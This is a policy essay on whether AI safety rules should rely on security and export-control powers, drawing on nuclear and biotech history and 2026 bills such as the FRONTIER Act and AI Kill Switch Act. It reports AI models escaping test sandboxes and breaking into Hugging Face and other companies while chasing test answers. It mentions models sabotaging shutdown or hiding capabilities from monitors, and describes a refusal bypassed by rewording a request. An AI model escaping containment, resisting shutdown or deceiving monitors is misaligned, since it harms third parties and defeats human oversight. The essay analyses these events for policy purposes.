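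Rival states have sometimes agreed on restrictions, too. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, lists ten attempts that Sears studied and counts four as at least partly successful, including those on biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. President Nixon had already abandoned the American programme in 1969, so the treaty required little more of the United States. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly went on developing biological weapons. By keeping nuclear weapons from other countries, the superpowers could protect both humanity and their own advantage.

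Sears is therefore probably right that rivalry makes joint control unlikely when leaders think a weapon could decide a war. Rivals can still agree where they expect to lose little or where nobody will check compliance. Appeals to humanity don't remove the suspicion between them. A Soviet physicist who advised his country's delegation in 1946 expected any international agency to be "in reality, probably… American". In a reply to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a similar doubt in their title, *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*

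### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a colleague called to ask why he wanted to take the risk. Berg dismissed the worry at first but dropped the experiment a few months later. In July 1974 he and other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two kinds of work as giving bacteria a drug resistance they did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can copy.

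In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and replaced most of the pause with a sliding scale on which, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* puts it, containment "should match the estimated risk as closely as possible". The National Institutes of Health turned this into guidelines in 1976, which were binding on every institution it funded and which private companies followed voluntarily. The agency relaxed many of the rules as evidence came in, and Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judge that the original fears were greatly overstated.

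Participants at Asilomar did not need a foreign enemy to justify caution. The researchers handling an altered microbe were the people most likely to catch it, and many of them depended on the same funder. *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet, so restricting it would not affect any customers. This supports the idea that restraint is easiest before people depend on a technology, and weakens the idea that restraint requires a threat to the state.

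The organizers also made agreement easier by leaving out biological warfare, the subject most likely to involve an enemy. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), a working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military uses. The organizers kept this out of their statement, and Baltimore explained that some participants saw it as a question of free inquiry. By then the Soviet Union had started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique, which careful laboratory practice in California could not stop.

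Scientists also did not have to give up very much under the Asilomar restrictions. Most could do the experiments they wanted once they had the right equipment. Distillations, a magazine about the history of science, recounts a 1977 interview with Berg, who had started the process. By then there had been a research pause and a public outcry. Berg called speaking out "the right thing to do" at the time, but did not know whether he would do it again.

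### Six kinds of cost

Lost sales are the easiest cost to count, partly because companies have good reason to track them. They do the most damage in small markets. Nvidia kept growing after losing much of its Chinese business, but satellite makers had few customers worldwide and could not easily replace those they lost.

Weaker civilian security is harder to measure in money, and it can harm people who have never heard of the rule. Export-grade encryption left ordinary websites open to attack fifteen years after the government stopped requiring it. The 2026 order had a similar but smaller effect, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from organizations using it to defend their systems.

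Restrictions on research do more damage when scientists cannot tell what is forbidden. The National Security Agency's voluntary review of cryptography papers did little harm, but the 2025 pause in pathogen research left some scientists in doubt for more than a year. The total damage from such restrictions is unknown because nobody can count the experiments that scientists never proposed.

Straining an alliance is a harm in itself, and it also makes a rule less effective, because the annoyed ally may be an alternative supplier, as Europe was for satellites. The chip controls have gone better because the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own rules.

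The worst hidden mistakes, such as the plutonium injections and the secret release of radioactive iodine, came from nuclear secrecy. Nothing comparable has come to light in the other cases, but that is only mildly reassuring, since well-hidden mistakes would still be unknown.

Rules also outlive their purpose, especially when the officials who run them cannot change them, as with the rules on satellites. The National Institutes of Health, by contrast, could revise its own DNA guidelines, and repeatedly did. But a rule that officials can easily loosen is also easy to bargain away, as the sales of H200 chips to China suggest.

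### What a delay is worth

Early restrictions seldom keep a technology from a determined state forever. What they usually buy is time. A simple calculation compares the value of that time with the cost of the rule:

net benefit = (years of delay × value of each year's delay) − (yearly cost × years in force)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule delays a rival's access to a machine by three years. Each year of delay is worth $4 billion to the country that imposed the rule, and the rule costs that country $1.5 billion a year for as long as it lasts.

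| Years in force (invented example) | Benefit so far | Cost so far | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 8 | $12 billion | $12 billion | 0 |
| 15 | $12 billion | $22.5 billion | −$10.5 billion |

The rule's net benefit peaks at the end of the third year, when the rival gets the machine. After that, the rule brings no further benefit and loses $1.5 billion a year. By the end of the eighth year, these losses have cancelled out the earlier gains, so a government that keeps the rule for fifteen years would have done better never to impose it. Officials who look back only on the first three years could still honestly call it a success.

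In practice nobody is sure when the third year ends. In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up on the atomic bomb within four years. Zaidi and Dafoe report that many people in government were far more confident. In 1948 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. An American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. An error like that matters a great deal in the calculation, because if the rule in the example delayed the rival by only one year, it would start losing money overall after two years and eight months.

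Only the delay caused by a restriction itself should count as its benefit. Soviet computing would probably have lagged even without export controls, and encryption spread slowly even among Americans, who could buy it freely. A restriction can also shorten the delay by giving a rival's companies a protected market in which to improve. Some of its harms grow as foreign suppliers appear, and some continue after repeal, as happened with the weak encryption keys.

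The value of a year's delay depends on how a government uses it. A year might be enough to repair vulnerable software or negotiate a treaty. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not get an agreement on joint control, though Zaidi and Dafoe argue that almost any diplomatic approach would have failed.

Delaying a danger as large as nuclear war by a year could be valuable enough to make nearly any sacrifice seem acceptable. Judge Warren reasoned in much this way when he blocked the hydrogen bomb article. But a restriction has this value only if it causes a delay. The Soviet Union, the main target of the 1946 Act, had most of the important secrets before the Act took effect, so the Act may have delayed it very little.

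## Whether AI safety rules can take the security route

Security powers best suit AI dangers in which a hostile outsider needs something a government can withhold. A foreign agency might want a model for hacking, a terrorist might want help with a biological weapon, and a spy might want to copy a model's weights. Other dangers can arise without an outsider. A model might escape its developer's control, a company might use an unsafe model internally, or people already in power might use AI to make themselves very hard to remove.

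### Dangers with an enemy

Hacking is the AI risk that best fits the security route, and the government has already used its powers against it. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, and the National Security Agency can designate a model as dangerous if the developer volunteers it for testing. But export law restricts foreigners, so officials can't use it directly against an American criminal. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a hacker can switch to another company's model.

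Someone making a biological weapon needs materials as well as advice, so the government can also intervene outside the AI industry. It already regulates listed pathogens and synthetic DNA orders, but the DNA screening rule applies only to federally funded research, so it would not cover a terrorist using his own money. Congress could close that gap without regulating AI.

Export law is less useful against the theft of weights. Commerce could again require a licence to send weights abroad, but thieves would ignore it. A legal duty on AI developers to protect their weights would help more, but no general federal law imposes one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make large developers publish a safety plan that covers the protection of unpublished weights. An outside auditor would check every year that they followed it.

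### Dangers without one

Export powers require a foreign recipient, so they may not cover a model that breaks out of a test in California and damages a company's computers in New York. A president could revive the reporting duties that Biden based on the Defense Production Act, but those duties gave officials information without the power to stop a model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) points out that no rule requires developers to keep a working way to intervene when a model misbehaves.

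Some states have gone further than Congress. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists frontier AI safety laws from California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's main sponsors, issued a revised summary, under which the bill would keep state laws that offer more protection than the federal one.

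A company may use a model to write software or run experiments for months before releasing it to customers. The deemed export rule could keep foreign employees away from the weights, but the danger of such internal use does not depend on an employee's nationality. The White House accord of September asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, but nobody can enforce it.

Security powers are least suited to preventing the concentration of power at home, because the government that holds them might be the source of the danger. Officials could use AI to watch political opponents, or to replace civil servants who would refuse an unlawful order. The main protections are courts, elections, competition law and oversight by Congress, and the exemptions that make security rules fast weaken some of them. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance,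 the Pentagon responded by using a security power. The FRONTIER Act would also help little here, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government".

### Copies that nobody can recall

A government that locks up a kilogram of plutonium knows that nobody else has that kilogram, but a thief can copy an AI model's weights without removing the original. Some developers also release "open weights", which anyone can download. A developer that later regrets this can take the file off its own website but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

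The June 2026 letter worked because users could reach Anthropic's models only through computers the company controlled. The same letter to the developer of an open model would stop only new downloads from that developer. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

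Computing power is an obvious candidate for restriction, though restricting it limits training much more than use. Suppose an open model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, for a total of 1,000 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold the model and a little working data. The November 2026 rule on rented chips applies from about 760 H200s. A small group of attackers could therefore run the model on about a hundredth of the computing power at which the rule covers a data centre.

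After a developer publishes a model, limits on chips would still affect someone who wanted to run thousands of copies at once or train a better successor. Screening DNA orders would work whichever model a customer had consulted. But if a hacker needs only one copy of a good open model, the last effective chance to intervene is before the developer publishes it.

### Falling costs and private expertise

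The FRONTIER Act reuses the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, 10^26 training calculations, so its threshold would also become less useful as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If a model took 2 × 10^26 calculations to train this year, an equally dangerous one would take about 6.7 × 10^25 next year, and the law would not cover it.

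The bill requires officials to review the threshold at least every two years and to take such gains in efficiency into account, but it only lets them raise the number. A reasonable argument for this is that the newest abilities usually appear first in the largest models, and by the time a small company can afford to reproduce them, others can too, so restricting that company may achieve little. But Congress would have to pass another law if a small model turned out to be unusually dangerous.

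Governments also know less about AI than they did about nuclear weapons. In 1946 most Americans who understood the bomb had worked for the state. Today AI companies employ many of the people who know how frontier models behave, and a government that wants to test an unreleased model needs the company's help. The FRONTIER Act would have developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hire licensed outside organizations to assess their precautions. The assessors would have access to unredacted records, and if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry, which may be difficult when the industry trained so many of the experts. It would also have congressional auditors report every year on whether enough qualified organizations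 exist.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it, that it is hard to detect, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful, because researchers often use it to explain why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

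According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord found that Soviet spies got through even the security at Los Alamos, and concluded that a leading AI developer could not count on keeping its key ideas secret either. Rivals would stay close behind, so a developer that postponed safety research until just before powerful AI arrived would have hardly any time to do it. This argument requires only that spies can steal ideas in both fields, so it holds even if chips do not resemble uranium.

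Proposals to copy nuclear controls depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Several of the works treat advanced chips as a chokepoint equivalent to bomb material. The comparison is reasonable for training a large model, but it fails once someone publishes the weights, because people can then download the model and run it on eight chips, whereas plutonium has to be physically obtained.

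Hatz also says that nuclear history has made ambitious proposals, such as international control, seem worth discussing. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the proposals would work. Her method probably favours the comparison, because she left out works that made no recommendations for AI. Writers who found no useful lessons in nuclear history would have been less likely to be included.

### The breach at Hugging Face

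On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked another company during an internal test of their hacking ability. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment. While looking for answers to the test, they then compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

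Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. They cited the breach in their announcement and called the danger "no longer theoretical". However, the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, developed from a June draft. The breach gave both bills publicity, but news of it cannot have inspired them. As with the satellite controls, the measure did not closely match the incident.

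The Kill Switch Act fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were being tested. A government lawyer could answer that the attack happened outside the test environment, even if it began inside, and the bill does define red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. That reading is plausible, but the sponsors could have settled the point by changing a few words before they introduced the bill.

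Its definition of a covered company could also exclude new models. The company must offer the system to others and must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the emergency power would not apply to a model released this year until at least January, because the model had no revenue last year. This would exclude GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, whose shutdown in June the sponsors also cited. The gap matters because officials know least about new models, though Homeland Security could rewrite the definition by rule or read "technology" to mean a whole family of models.

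### Four designs

The main proposals differ in whether officials must wait for an incident, and in how soon a company can make them defend their decision.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | A preliminary determination at first; a written finding of facts for a final order | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court in Washington | Introduced in the House on 23 July; revised summary in November, without new text |
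| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has already occurred | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | A determination that the incident occurred, with no stated standard of proof | Petition to the Secretary, and a federal appeals court | In a House committee in late November |
| Senate draft | A model that the government judges unsafe to release | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal court | No published text by mid-September |
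| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign use of controlled technology over a network | Commerce Department | The usual forecasts under export law | Very limited, as for other export controls | Passed the House in January |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Few other proposals would let the government act before any customer had the model. The risk would have to come from one of three sources: help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill covers loss of control as well as foreign misuse, so the Secretary could act without identifying an enemy.

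The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supported it. A final order would need a written finding, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding every 90 days to keep the order in force.

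These rules would have given Anthropic more than it got in June, when officials gave it only verbal evidence, but they would not have got it into court much sooner. Judges could review an order during the provisional stage only on constitutional grounds, and the June controls ended after 18 days. A future administration could also impose a short ban, obtain concessions and withdraw the order before a judge reviewed it. But it would have to send Congress a copy of the order and its preliminary reasons within three days.

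Anthropic's best argument in June, that competing models could find the same software flaws, might also have been weaker under the bill. It excludes information that the public can get elsewhere in similar form, but only "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company could not use this exclusion by pointing to another chatbot. The company could still argue that the help was already "publicly available" under the main definition. The drafters may have wanted to stop companies from excusing themselves by pointing to one another, but the clause also lets officials restrict an American model when an equally capable foreign one stays online.

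The FRONTIER Act would be the only authority under which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Whether this would end improvised bans depends on the reason officials give. A later Commerce Secretary could cite the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did in June, and argue that the new limits did not apply. A court could reject that argument if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but a company might struggle to prove that it was.

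The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower about when the government can act. Before any incident, companies would have to maintain a way to shut down their systems, but Homeland Security could issue an emergency order only after one. Incidents include at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but also behaviour that may not have hurt anyone yet, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its capabilities from a monitor. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, which is a quicker route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act offers.

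Neither House bill could do much about open weights already in circulation. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a system through a hosted or similar service, and they cannot switch off a copy on someone else's computer. An order under the FRONTIER Act would apply to modified versions of a model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and others who knowingly acted with them. The FRONTIER Act's main advantage is that the Secretary could stop a developer from publishing the weights.

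The Senate draft would also let the government act before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the draft would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who should run the tests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described the work as addressing biological and nuclear threats. Those are much easier to present as security matters than a model that disobeys its developer.

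The Remote Access Security Act relies on export controls and does not address domestic accidents. It would strengthen Commerce's claim that it can regulate foreigners who use American technology over the internet, which was one of the weakest parts of the June order. Because it would amend the 2018 export statute, it would keep that law's exemptions from public comment and most court review.

### Whether these would still be rules before harm

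In the Hugging Face breach, an AI system broke into another company's computers without anyone telling it to attack that company. A rule against that kind of hacking would now follow harm, much as American drug law followed the deaths of 1937, although the breach did far less damage. A rule against a model that kills more than 50 people would still come before the harm. The FRONTIER Act covers both kinds of harm. The Kill Switch Act would let officials act on warning signs but would not punish anyone for a forecast.

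This gives lawmakers a way to argue for AI safety rules without relying on a foreign threat. In August, Lieu called for his bill to pass this year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorized hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). His office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters supported requiring a way to shut AI systems down. Voters can easily support such a requirement when the question mentions no drawbacks, so the result is weak evidence of how they would react if officials switched off a service they used every day.

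But supporters still use security language. In the sponsors' announcement, one advocate called shutdown powers a "national security necessity", and another compared them to the brakes that let cars go fast. The bill is mainly about a model that no enemy controls, yet it gives the power to a security department.

Public alarm has not yet produced a law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. After the breach, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Its sponsors had not published a revised text by late November, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). By then Lieu was more likely to be heard, because House Democrats had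 elected him to their fourth-highest post and would take control of the chamber in January. He still wanted Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the end of the year.

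## Whether AI safety rules should take the security route

People who want governments to handle AI safety as a security matter usually argue that severe harm may come without an earlier accident to warn of it, and that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. They add that security agencies already hold the relevant evidence and powers, and that both parties will support a security measure. These claims are all at least partly true, but they mostly support acting early, which a government can also do without security law.

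### Harm without a warning accident

Abiri (2025), a law professor, writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) "offers no second chances". He argues that nobody could recall, patch or contain a powerful system with the wrong goals once it was in use. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) more cautiously calls the major risks "difficult to fully anticipate or constrain in advance". In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for acting early because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it.

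The warnings so far include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that got out during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Google model entered the systems of three real companies after finding information online and guessing login details. These accidents taught officials a good deal about models that break into computers, but they don't show whether the first misuse of a model to make a pathogen would be small enough to learn from.

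In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that his company supported only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because laws written before the risks were clear might impose pointless duties and miss the real dangers. He thinks the hacking ability of recent models has now made the risks clear. That ability is a better reason to act than a forecast of one irreversible disaster, because other people can check it. But he wants to copy the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers and does not need to call the manufacturer a threat to the state.

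### The speed of lawmaking

Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they take so long to act. The record mostly supports him. Congress has passed none of the current AI safety bills, and the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

Slow lawmaking also helps explain why American officials used export controls against Anthropic in June. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis finds no other legal power that officials could have used to switch the models off at once. Emergency economic powers would have required a largely foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to directing production than to taking a product off the market. American law also has no provision for recalling AI models like the one it has for drugs.

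Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, suggests that the order was a contested safety measure "carried out through the wrong instrument". This is the best defence of the officials, who may have had a real concern and only one legal tool available. It also supports giving them a better one. Even a slow legislature needs to create a recall power only once, and officials could then use it within hours.

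### What security agencies know

Security agencies do have useful expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, tested two AI models on a simulated cyber-attack with several steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten. Krikorian cites this result in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* to show that more than one company's models had this ability. With only ten attempts each, a difference of one success is no reason to treat the two models differently.

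American officials appear to have made little use of such expertise in June. Christakis relays reports in *The New York Times* that the National Security Agency was not involved in the decision, although it had reportedly received the finding earlier. Some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. If those reports are right, the government had specialists who could have caught the problem before the order went out. Their knowledge is a good reason to require their opinion in an emergency, but it does not justify letting other officials act without consulting them.

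### Agreement between the parties

American politicians of both parties agree that AI matters to national security. Abiri quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz as saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell that "we want to win against China". Belfield wrote in 2024 that "profound national security concerns" had driven the first rules on frontier models in the United States, China, the EU and Britain. That description fits Biden's reporting requirements better than the EU's AI Act, which is mainly a product safety law.

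The agreement does not extend to what the government should do. President Trump revoked the duties Biden had imposed, citing American leadership in AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it America would lose the race to China. A politician who presents AI as a security matter may therefore win votes from both parties, many of them from people who want fewer safety rules.

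### When security means winning a race

Abiri calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government drops safety rules to get ahead and plans to deal with the damage later. He argues that this makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, safety rules slow companies enough to matter, and being first makes a country safer overall despite the dangers of a rushed release.

He has good evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American AI companies attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2024. Users' votes are a poor measure of hacking ability, but Epoch AI's estimate of an average seven-month gap also suggests that rivals catch up quickly.

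His evidence that safety rules cause little delay is weaker, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation. For a company with a seven-month lead, a safety review that delayed a release by one month would use up about a seventh of that lead. But the company could train its next model during the review, so the delays would not necessarily add up from one model to the next.

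A supporter of security framing could fairly reply that Abiri uses it himself. He judges deregulation by whether it makes a country more secure, and concludes that it makes biological weapons and propaganda easier to produce. His objection is to the rivalry framing, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's distinction between threats and risks suggests that this is only one kind of security framing. But safety advocates who warn of danger cannot control which kind politicians and companies adopt. In 2025, for example, OpenAI told the White House that state AI rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.

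The short leads Abiri describes are also a problem for safety rules. If other countries can match an American model within months, a rule that only American companies follow will soon stop protecting anyone from that model's abilities. Other countries would need similar rules, and they are harder to persuade if the US government describes AI as a race it intends to win.

### Secret standards and unequal treatment

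The June 2026 executive order kept its threshold for dangerous models secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a shared standard each company has to bargain with the government alone. A company that the Pentagon has just called a supply-chain risk would find it hard to refuse a request, even one that is officially voluntary. Companies also have a commercial reason to please officials, because cooperating may win them contracts.

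The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that the government restricted Anthropic's models but not GPT-5.5, which could do the same things. It warns that any future administration could use an export order against a company it finds inconvenient. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. But they never explained why they ordered Anthropic to act and only asked OpenAI.

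Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, describes the research that prompted the alarm. The researchers took open-source code with known security flaws, added some new ones, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems. The model refused, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead.

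Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, read the research paper and concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders ask for such repairs every day. Anthropic had chosen her and given her the paper, so her review was not fully independent. Officials could have published their own assessment in response, but they gave no technical findings when they lifted the controls.

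There is a reasonable case for keeping test questions and attack details secret, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, and a published attack method would help attackers. The standard itself can still be public, just as examiners publish the syllabus and pass mark before an exam but not the questions.

### Defenders and allies

The models that alarmed officials were also helping people repair software. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that the Firefox browser team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after Mythos Preview found them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, and 97 of the flaws had patches.

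The best argument for the June order is that only about 6% of the reported flaws had patches. If finding flaws is much quicker than fixing them, attackers with the same model could exploit many flaws before anyone repaired them, and a pause would give defenders time to catch up. Krikorian accepts that a control "can buy friction and time". But the order also took the models away from defenders, which slowed the repairs that would have made the pause worthwhile. Officials could have exempted approved organizations from the start instead of waiting two weeks.

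The benefit of a pause also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Rostoum expects Chinese models with weaker safeguards to match Fable 5 within months, and American export controls cannot stop a Chinese company from offering them. Her forecast may be wrong, but officials who order a shutdown should at least estimate how soon attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere.

Allies lost access to the models too. Christakis points out that the order restricted access by nationality and not by how dangerous people were, so it cut off a French or British expert protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. French politicians from the far right to the far left called for less dependence on American technology. According to RUSI, a group of British companies including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems announced plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

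Christakis doubts that Washington was aiming at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, Americans included, and he thinks the nationality rule came with the export statute. He is probably right about the motive, but a European hospital choosing a supplier still has to consider whether it could lose access again, and an unintentional cutoff would leave it no better off than a deliberate one. Some customers may turn to Chinese models they can download and keep. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

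### Foreign misuse and faulty systems

*AI security* usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes a definition of *AI safety* that covers failures nobody intended, such as software bugs or a model pursuing the wrong objective. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the same event was a security breach for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI. Officials who look mainly for foreign spies might miss the failure at OpenAI.

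Some security specialists now define their field more broadly, so that it includes faulty AI systems. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) includes AI agents "acting against the systems and infrastructure they operate within". Amodei likewise wants mandatory tests for loss of control alongside tests for hacking and biological weapons.

However, a broader definition of security in a research agenda does not change the law, and export powers still require a foreign recipient. If legislators adopted that definition and "security" came to cover every AI failure, officials could use secret and hurried procedures against ordinary product defects. A statute that named loss of control as a separate danger would cover the problem without stretching the meaning of security.

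### Rivalry with China

American controls give China's government a reason to suspect that safety proposals are meant to hold it back. Abiri finds that Washington resists strict global limits because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore them, while Beijing endorses responsible AI in principle but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Both governments signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but in his reading its only firm commitment was to meet again.

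People close to the Chinese leadership have discussed loss of control over AI despite the rivalry with the United States. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay describes a danger that American and Chinese officials could discuss without accusing each other, although one essay is not a negotiating position and the party risked little by publishing it.

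Belfield proposes institutions that would use chip controls to encourage cooperation. An International AI Agency would monitor whether countries regulated frontier models properly, and only countries it certified could import advanced chips. He thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods in his comparison each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. The United States and its allies might also train frontier models together, and would seek agreements with adversaries at the end.

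Belfield's plan gives China a reason to accept inspections only if China wants the chips on offer. That incentive looked weaker after Chinese officials told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, and it will weaken further if Huawei's chips improve. Belfield also warns that his proposals would make less sense if better methods let developers train frontier models with much less computing power. If Washington wants to trade access to chips for cooperation on safety, it probably has more to offer now than it will in ten years.

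### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act regulates models according to the risks they pose and does not require officials to name an enemy. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models before release and restrict access to them. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

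RUSI contrasts these powers with the American executive order because anyone can read the rules that grant them. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let the Commission demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to do so. The rules apply to every provider of a powerful model, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. But the code of practice that accompanies the Act requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it, and RUSI adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

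The summer's accidents are the first real test of the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

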